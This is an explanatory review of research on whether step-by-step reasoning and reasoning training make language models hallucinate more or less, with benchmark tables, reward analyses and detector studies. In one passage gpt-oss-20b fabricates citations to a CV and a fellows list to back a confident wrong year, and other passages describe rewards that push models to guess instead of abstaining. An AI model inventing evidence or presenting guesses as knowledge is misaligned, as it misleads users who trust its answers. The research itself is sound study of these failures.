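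The 95.0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A hallucination counts as new only if the earlier response was an abstention or a right answer, so if a model rarely gets such questions right, nearly all its new hallucinations must come from abstentions, whatever the cause. The totals are more convincing because right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%. If wrong answers rise by 25 points and accuracy hardly changes, abstentions must fall by about 25 points. Grok's figure is also informative, because longer reasoning could have turned those hallucinations into right answers and mostly didn't.

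Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES was an exception. When its budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the avoided hallucinations became correct answers. One question asked who would have been the British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the summary of the model's thinking ended at her new birth year, 1958, and the model answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, the summary continued to 1968, and the model correctly answered Harold Wilson.

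Extra computation can also make a model abstain more often. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common answer. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them, but the hallucination ratio fell for all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided hallucinations again became abstentions, probably because wrong guesses tend to differ from one attempt to the next, while "I don't know" is always the same answer and so can be the most common one.

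### Signs of confirmation bias

Longer reasoning may make a guess seem better supported, which makes the model more likely to answer. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Their main example is a question about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research.

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b went through several years between 2009 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it switched between 2008, 2004 and 2005, then supported 2005 by citing, as if from memory, an entry on his CV and a list of fellows on the AAAI website, although it had access to neither. Its reasoning repeated several times that it should answer only if sure. It then wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer, but the correct year was 1993.

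The researchers also measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared in its reasoning. On SimpleQA, they appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the average fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that, at high effort, the model settles on a wrong answer earlier and spends the rest of its reasoning supporting it.

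These percentages are misleading because the chains differ so much in length. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was more than eight times longer at high effort. If a short chain has 100 tokens and a long one has 800, the wrong answer first appears at about token 46 in the short chain and token 138 in the long one. Counted in tokens, the wrong answer appears later at high effort, and more text follows it (about 662 tokens in this example, compared with 54).

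The model could be using that extra text to check its answer or to justify it. The Mylopoulos example looks like justification because the model invented its evidence, and it resembles the reasoning chains in which Lu and colleagues found models inventing facts to fit a false premise. But one example can't show how often this happens, and nobody changed the model's first guess to see whether the later evidence changed with it.

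### What longer reasoning can't add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer reasoning can't help with some questions. Suppose a user asks a model for an obscure person's birthday. The model can't work out the date from the question or from other people's birthdays. If the date wasn't in the training data, the model won't find it, however long it reasons.

The formal version uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while reasoning and *R* its final answer. Without search, *T* depends on *A* only through what the model learned in training, and *R* depends on *A* only through *T*. Each stage can lose information about the correct answer but can't create any:

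I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *T*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, and another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts it into a limit on accuracy. If there are *m* equally likely answers and the model holds *I* bits of information about the correct one, its chance of answering correctly is at most (*I* + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*.

For a birthday, *m* is 365 and log₂ *m* is about 8.5, so a model with no information about the date can be right at most 12% of the time. This limit is quite loose, since a blind guess is right only 1 time in 365, or about 0.3%. With three bits of information, the limit rises to about 47%.

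By the same formula, the hallucination rate is at least the share of questions answered minus the limit on accuracy. A model that knows nothing about the birthdays and answers every question must get at least 88% of them wrong. If it answers half and abstains on the rest, it must get at least 38% of all the questions wrong. Once accuracy has reached its limit, a model that answers more questions must therefore hallucinate more.

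The argument's three main assumptions are that the model's weights don't change while it reasons, that it gets no outside information, and that the possible answers are equally likely and independent from one question to the next. Zhao and colleagues show that the last assumption can be relaxed. If some answers are much more likely than others, a model can do well by guessing the most common one, and the limit becomes less restrictive.

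The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that the tested models had reached their limits. It covers everything stored in the weights, including facts that a model can't recall even with reasoning on, like some in Calderon and colleagues' models. It also doesn't address how often a model will choose to answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

They tested the assumption about outside information by giving GPT-5 mini 200 difficult research questions with and without a search tool. When the model could search for new evidence, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by more than ten percentage points.

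### When the prompt contains the evidence

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested newer models on questions about small worlds whose exact state a program could check. Most answers depended on information in the prompt, so the limit on stored facts mattered much less. *HalluWorld* counts any false claim about these worlds as a hallucination, including simple reasoning mistakes, which is a broader definition than most researchers use.

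One world was a grid of rooms containing doors, keys, fire and rising water. "Causal" questions were about what would happen next, such as whether a gate would lock again after someone took a key off a pressure plate. Another set of questions covered long records of commands typed into a computer terminal. Some of these questions could not be answered from the record, and the correct response was to say so.

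The table shows the percentage of wrong answers at each level of reasoning.

| Model and reasoning level | Grid: all questions | Grid: causal questions | Terminal: all questions | Terminal: uncertainty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 4.8% | 24.5% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5, low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 5.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 4.8% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
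| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 7.2% | 19.7% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 8.1% | 25.0% | 19.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 7.7% | 24.0% | 17.8% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 8.0% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | 8.1% | 27.1% | 13.8% | 35.6% |

In the grid world, more reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse, mainly on causal questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting events gives a model more chances to invent steps, but they did not test this. In the terminal records, more reasoning helped both models overall.

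They also suggest that reasoning makes GPT-5.5 less able to abstain, because it did worse on the uncertainty questions at low and medium effort than with no reasoning. The evidence for this is thin, since the gap between 19.2% and 22.1% is only three answers out of about 105, and the model did best at high effort.

The largest effect was in chess. With thinking on, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 48.3% to 0.3% on questions such as whether a piece has a defender or whether a move would leave a king in check. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 39.7% to 19.8%. These gains are partly due to the token limits. Liu and colleagues normally allowed 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for thinking, so a model with thinking off had little room to work through a position. The result still fits the general pattern, because a chess position contains everything needed to work out the answer.

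### When the only right response is to abstain

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to produce more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted a response as a hallucination if it described one of these invented things as real.

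They compared gpt-oss-20b at low and medium effort. The results below are for invented technical terms.

| Question about the term | Hallucinated at low effort | Hallucinated at medium effort | Responses finished at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Where did it originate? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% |

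The model usually identified a term as invented when asked directly, but often treated it as real when the question assumed that it was. More reasoning seemed to help with every kind of question, and the model also treated invented events, places and works as real less often.

Most of this improvement is uncertain because the rates leave out responses that ran out of tokens. At medium effort, the model finished only about a quarter of its answers to questions about where a term originated, and the unfinished ones might have contained more hallucinations. The improvement on questions about meanings is more certain, because even if every unfinished response had been a hallucination, the rate would have been about 53%, still slightly below the 55% at low effort. At high effort, the model finished so few responses that Jung and Gonen reported no hallucination rates.

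### Why the same model can move in opposite directions

Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b hallucinate more in Zhao and colleagues' test but apparently less in Jung and Gonen's. The results probably differ partly because only Zhao and colleagues told the model to answer only when sure. In their test, extra reasoning led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Without that instruction, in Jung and Gonen's test, the model readily described things that don't exist when reasoning effort was low, and extra reasoning gave it a chance to recognize that they weren't real.

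The results from turning thinking on give this explanation some support. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B rarely abstained with thinking off and did so much more often with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained less often with it on. But permission to abstain can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues repeated their SimpleQA test on several models without the instruction to abstain, and hallucination ratios were more than 90% for Qwen3-8B and more than 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Longer reasoning did not consistently lower these ratios.

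The questions also differ. SimpleQA asks about real people and events, so a model can always find a plausible name or year and argue for it. An invented term gives the model less material for a plausible answer, and trying longer to recall the term may reveal that there is nothing to recall. With chess and terminal records, the model can check its answer against the prompt.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the amount of reasoning. When told to answer only if sure, GPT-5 mini left more than 80% of questions unanswered. Without that instruction, it left 37% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered at low reasoning effort. Niimi's prompt demanded ten complete references, whether or not the model could recall ten suitable articles. A model given that kind of instruction can't abstain when uncertain, so reasoning can only help it find an answer that meets the request or change which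 mistake it makes.

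## How training models to reason affects hallucination

Training a model to reason changes its weights, unlike switching reasoning on or off. It can therefore affect which facts the model recalls and how readily it answers "I don't know", as well as how it reasons.

### How developers train a model to reason

Developers first train a model to predict text from a large collection of documents. They then teach it to reason by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

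In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, each with a question, a long chain of thought and an answer. Developers call this distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples. Distillation can produce a small reasoning model with relatively little compute, but the small model may learn the style of the examples without the knowledge behind them. If an example gives the date of an obscure treaty, a model that doesn't know the date still learns to write one at that point.

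Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, as it did for R1-Zero. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Most of the questions come from maths and programming, where a program can check the answer.

DeepSeek-AI found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text, and that fine-tuning the model on examples first solved these problems. Developers now use both methods to train most leading reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what each contributes. Fine-tuning widens the range of approaches a model tries but can harm its performance on unfamiliar tasks. Reinforcement learning repairs some of that harm. It also narrows the range of approaches, so the model more often solves on its first attempt problems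 it could already solve given many attempts.

### Why rewarding only right answers favours guessing

If a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and anything else with 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing can then only help the model's score. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If the penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

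| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues make this argument mainly about benchmarks, but it applies equally to a training reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of eight attempts is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know", the right answer scores about +2.6 after GRPO scales the rewards, and the other seven score about −0.4 each. Training therefore discourages the abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer. If all eight attempts are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns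 nothing from them.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Training on solvable maths problems does little to reward a model for abstaining, but the habit of always answering may or may not carry over to questions about history. Yu and colleagues think several compatible findings support the idea that rewards favour answering, including signs that reasoning models refuse fewer unanswerable questions. They say nobody has yet run the decisive experiment, in which researchers would train copies of one model with different, randomly assigned rewards, then count hallucinations, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

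### The PersonQA result

The question became prominent in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a report on the models' safety tests. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1. OpenAI also gave results for SimpleQA:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
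| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: remainder | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The card doesn't give the exact denominator for the hallucination rate. The rate is probably the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, because accuracy and hallucination add up to 99% or 100% for the two newer models on SimpleQA. The remainder would then be mostly abstentions.

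On that reading, o3 answered 29 more of every 100 PersonQA questions than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The share of attempts that were wrong also rose, from 25% for o1 to 36% for o3, but that could be simply because o3 attempted harder questions. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less world knowledge, and said the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

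The result compares o1, which was already a reasoning model, with a later reasoning model, so it provides little evidence about whether reasoning training causes hallucination. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it produced, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA (Willison, 2025).

### What later system cards report

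OpenAI has since reported fewer hallucinations in several releases. Its GPT-5 system card presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and reports significant advances in reducing hallucinations. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in internal tests. This is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

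OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made errors substantially less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated the reported error significantly less often, with especially large gains at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

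Choosing conversations this way could also exaggerate the improvement. If GPT-5.6 Sol made some of the reported errors, the test includes questions chosen because that model failed them, so almost any new model would look better by comparison.

These results aren't comparable with the PersonQA series. PersonQA consists of short questions with known answers, while GPT-6 Astra's evaluation counts even a single mistake in a long ChatGPT response against the model. The amount of reasoning also varies. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way.

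A shared outside test is more useful for comparing developers. On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as GPT-5 did, even though its version of the test was harder. So today's leading reasoning models probably hallucinate much less than those of 2025 on questions of this kind. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because newer models also differ in size, data and how their developers teach them to abstain.

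### Twelve pairs of models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tried to better isolate the effect of training by pairing each reasoning model with a related non-reasoning model. They tested 12 pairs, without search, on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and 17,944 easier trivia questions from TriviaQA. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers.

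| Training and pair | SimpleQA accuracy: before / after | TriviaQA accuracy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% / 28.5% | 76.8% / 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 5.8% / 6.7% | 61.1% / 65.1% |
| GLM-4-9B / GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% / 4.5% | 48.2% / 50.6% |
| GLM-4-32B-Base / GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% / 9.0% | 68.1% / 70.8% |
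| **Reinforcement learning only** | | |
| MiMo-7B-Base / MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% / 1.8% | 45.4% / 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B / DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% / 5.9% | 54.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% / 5.9% | 64.1% / 58.5% |
| **Distillation only** | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B / R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% / 5.2% | 64.3% / 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% / 7.4% | 64.1% / 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B / R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% / 3.9% | 63.2% / 47.2% |
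| Llama-3.3-70B / R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% / 16.9% | 74.1% / 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base / Qwen3-14B | 7.8% / 5.2% | 60.6% / 62.3% |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both sets of questions. Each of the other eight did worse on average across the two sets, although four improved slightly on one set. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence of training reduces hallucination but either half alone increases it.

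The gains are limited evidence about the effect of training models to reason, because the pairs compare different things. The Qwen3-32B pair is one model with thinking on and off, so it shows the effect of reasoning at the time of answering. DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller GLM model were compared with chat versions, because DeepSeek's base model would have taken too much computing power to run and the GLM developers had not released the smaller model's base version. Only the larger GLM pair compares a fully trained reasoning model with a base model, and its gains were 0.6 and 2.7 points.

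The losses also vary widely. Three of the five distilled models lost two points or less on average, while MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two-thirds of its TriviaQA accuracy. Many models in these groups are small or experimental. A company's flagship model gets both kinds of training, but it also gets more data and more careful testing, and any of these could explain its better results.

A more basic problem is that the scores measure only accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as an invented answer. A model that learned to say "I don't know" more often could therefore appear to hallucinate more. In Zhao and colleagues' test, for example, turning thinking on slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy but more than halved its wrong answers.

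### Repeated errors and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues looked for two behaviours that might explain the losses. In "flaw repetition", the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in slightly different words and may run out of room before it answers. When asked what Daemon Targaryen says to Rhaenyra about fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated variations of one false quotation and never gave an answer. In "think-answer mismatch", the answer departs from the reasoning. A distilled model hesitantly settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, then answered Fred Hager. (The band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names are wrong, although the paper lists Keppard as correct.)

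The researchers had Qwen3-32B look for these behaviours in wrong answers from one model of each type:

| Model | Flaw repetition: SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch: SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (both kinds of training) | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distillation only) | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

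Repetition and mismatches were both most common in models with only one kind of training, but they can't explain the whole loss in accuracy. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. At the rates in the table, repetition and mismatches affected at most 12.5% of all the questions. Even if the model would otherwise have got all of those right, more than a third of its 20-point loss would remain. Also, a model that repeats itself until it reaches its output limit has failed to answer, rather than given a false answer.

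Another possible cause, that heavy retraining overwrites stored facts, predicts nearly the reverse of what the researchers found when they measured how far the weights had moved. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had changed almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points. This makes it more likely that DeepMath-Zero still had many of the facts but had become worse at producing them.

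Training also affected how well a model's consistency indicated its accuracy. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten but is right on only 70% of such questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. The average gap on TriviaQA fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, even though Qwen3-14B had become slightly more accurate on those questions. Trusting Qwen3-14B's most common answer across several attempts would therefore be less reliable than its accuracy suggests.

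### A different result for DeepSeek-R1

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that even DeepSeek-R1, which had both kinds of reasoning training, hallucinated more afterward. They used three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; HaluEval-QA, where the model must pick the correct one of two answers; and HalluQA, which is in Chinese.

| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful | HaluEval-QA: correct | HalluQA: truthful |
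|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

The two papers agree about distilled models, which make up four of Li and Ng's six pairs, but not about DeepSeek-R1, and the survey by Hu and colleagues treats the question as open. Both results could be right, since recalling an obscure fact is a different task from resisting a popular falsehood. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also complicates Li and Ng's conclusion because it beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, although the two models were developed separately and so are not a matched pair.

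Some of the scores are too low to reflect ignorance alone. A model that picked between two answers at random would get about 50% on HaluEval-QA, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6%. The model probably often failed to give its choice in the expected format, so the test may partly measure how well a model follows that format.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA responses in which DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and DeepSeek-V3 was right. Most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. They give three mathematical reasons why a reward based only on the final answer might cause this:

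- **Noisy learning.** If the model is right with probability *p*, most attempts on a hard question teach it nothing and a few change it a lot. The standard deviation of the update is √((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) times its average size, which is about 10 times when *p* is 1%.
- **Randomness.** To find rare correct answers, the model has to keep trying varied ones, and many of those are false.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training has no signal with which to correct it.

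The last of these is the most convincing, but it explains why an error survives training, not why training would create new ones. The argument about randomness fits poorly with other research because, according to Hu and colleagues, basic reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied.

### Rewarding true steps

To reduce hallucination, Li and Ng reward the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Their method, FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences and uses an automatic checker to compare each one with passages from Wikipedia. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and a neutral one 0, and FSPO adds the average to the reward for the answer. If six of ten sentences are supported and two are contradicted, the reasoning adds 0.4, so the total is 1.4 with a right answer and 0.4 with a wrong one.

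FSPO then adjusts the training signal for each sentence, discouraging false sentences even when the attempt did well overall and encouraging true ones even when it did badly. Without this adjustment, a lucky answer would reinforce all the text that came before it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. Its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the answer, led to lower scores on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. This comparison is the paper's best evidence because it used the same model and data.

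This result supports the remedy more than it supports the claim that reasoning training causes hallucination. It also agrees with the chemistry experiment by Li, Ren and colleagues, in which a similar reward sharply reduced the number of invented chemical groups. Both methods need something to check the steps against, such as Wikipedia passages or chemistry software, and many questions have no such source.

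### Comparing reasoning with a direct answer

A newer method does not check each step. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, start from cases where reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In one example, a model correctly said with thinking off that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. On TriviaQA, turning thinking on changed 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. Some of these changes would happen between any two runs, because the model samples its answers.

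MARGO modifies GRPO. For each question, the model answers six times with thinking and twice directly, and training compares all eight answers. Suppose two of the six thinking attempts are right. If training compared only those six, each right one would score about 1.4 and each wrong one about −0.7. If both direct answers are also right, each wrong thinking attempt scores −1, so training discourages it more strongly. If both direct answers are wrong, each right thinking attempt scores about 1.7, so training encourages it more strongly. The model learns to reason in ways that improve on its direct answers.

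| Average accuracy on six sets of factual questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, thinking off | 20.29% | 25.72% |
| Original model, thinking on | 22.81% | 27.59% |
| Ordinary GRPO, thinking on | 23.31% | 27.92% |
| MARGO | 25.49% | 29.57% |

The largest gains were on SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy rose from 4.1% to 10.0% for the smaller model and from 4.6% to 9.0% for the larger one. Average scores on three maths competitions also rose, by 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the method improved factual accuracy without reducing reasoning ability.

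The improvement depended on both the training method and the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues used questions on which the model did clearly better with thinking on or clearly better with it off. When they trained Qwen3-4B on random questions from the same source instead, its average was 22.85%, almost the same as with no extra training. Ordinary GRPO on the selected questions gained only half a point.

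Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that the models hallucinate less. MARGO's reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining still earns no more than a wrong answer. The scores again measure only accuracy. A model that gets 10% of SimpleQA-Verified right could be answering the other 90% of questions wrongly or declining most of them, and that difference matters far more to a user than a six-point gain in accuracy.

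### The missing experiment

Yu and colleagues set out what it would take to show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. One specified change must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability under otherwise matched conditions. If Δ*R* is the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, the result must satisfy

Δ*R* > δ*R* and Δ*F* < −δ*F*

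where δ*R* and δ*F* are the smallest differences that matter, chosen in advance. For a training experiment, both versions must start from the same model, with the other training choices controlled, and face the same questions and the same judge. The result must also be statistically secure for both changes together.

They examined 58 sources and found none that met the test, even when they dropped the requirements about thresholds and statistical uncertainty. The reasons vary by study. Yao and colleagues' pairs differ in data, rewards and training methods, and the paper has no separate measure of reasoning ability. Li and Ng measured maths as well as factuality, but FSPO changed the training for both together. Studies of longer reasoning often keep the model fixed but measure its length in tokens, and more tokens don't necessarily mean better reasoning.

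A study can fail this test and still have found real harm. Suppose a study sets both thresholds at 2 points and finds that training raises maths scores by 10 points and lowers factual accuracy by 4. It passes if the plausible range for the factual loss is 3 to 6 points and the maths gain is equally certain. It fails if the range runs from a 9-point loss to a 1-point gain, even though harm is still the most likely explanation. A study that never measured maths would fail no matter how far its factual scores fell. That none of the 58 sources passed therefore mostly reflects how researchers designed and reported their studies. The trade-off could be common, rare or limited to certain kinds of training, and this evidence doesn't show which.

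The medical experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes fairly close to the required design. They tested one model on the same questions before and after retraining. The retrained model gave more correct answers but made more factual errors in its reasoning. But medical licensing questions test knowledge as well as reasoning, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model reasoned better. The same training reduced errors in Mistral-7B, so even a clear positive result might apply only to the model and data that produced it.

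## Why errors are harder to detect after step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning can reduce the number of wrong answers while making the remaining ones harder to detect. This matters for software that has to decide which answers to show without looking anything up, and for people, who may find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with reasons.

### Detecting errors without outside evidence

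When there is no source for checking an answer claim by claim, a detector can look for signs that the model was uncertain. One sign is low probabilities for the tokens in its answer. These probabilities are often summarized as perplexity, which is 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the probabilities fall. Another sign is disagreement among the model's answers when the detector asks the same question several times. Some detectors use activations, the numbers the network computes internally. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is.

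Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, using the formula −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. If a model gives each of four options a 25% probability, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The formula also works for answers sampled repeatedly to the same question. If seven out of ten answers are "1911", two are "1912" and one is "1910", the entropy is about 1.16 bits, and if all ten agree, it is zero. Semantic entropy is calculated after grouping answers by meaning, so different wordings of one answer count as the same.

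Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

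The best detection method depends on the type of question. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 88% on trivia answers from the small model Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 66% for token probabilities. On medical questions, both scored about 69%.

All these methods detect uncertainty rather than falsehood, so they can miss a wrong answer that a model gives consistently and confidently, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out.

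### How reasoning affects the detectors

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how reasoning before answering affects hallucination detectors. They began with multiple-choice questions and three open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each model answered directly and with three reasoning prompts. The first was "Think about it step by step." The second, least-to-most prompting, had the model identify subproblems first. The third, minimum reasoning path prompting, was an instruction to perform as many basic operations as possible in each step.

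The table compares direct answers with the first prompt. The detector used only the probabilities that the model gave to the options.

| Model and test | Accuracy: direct / reasoning | Average entropy (paper's scale): direct / reasoning | AUROC: direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.50% / 97.67% | 23.96 / 6.63 | 85.98% / 77.39% |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 90.16% / 94.96% | 26.33 / 13.50 | 79.75% / 74.69% |
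| Llama, MMLU (academic subjects) | 80.79% / 91.57% | 46.94 / 21.39 | 79.97% / 76.07% |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 67.41% / 87.94% | 67.70 / 4.86 | 78.15% / 70.15% |
| DeepSeek, CommonsenseQA | 59.26% / 72.38% | 82.56 / 5.45 | 73.11% / 68.34% |
| DeepSeek, MMLU | 54.62% / 77.36% | 80.74 / 10.56 | 71.78% / 64.23% |

Reasoning made both DeepSeek and Llama more accurate and more confident, but their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. With reasoning, DeepSeek was more confident than Llama on every test, as measured by its lower entropy, despite making more mistakes.

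The loss in detection doesn't necessarily leave a user worse off. On ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, reasoning cut Llama's errors from about 111 to 27. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch about three-quarters of the 111 errors to leave as few. The AUROC of 77.39% is imprecise because it rests on only 27 errors, but the direction of the change is reliable. AUROC fell for both models with all three prompts on all three tests, including MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

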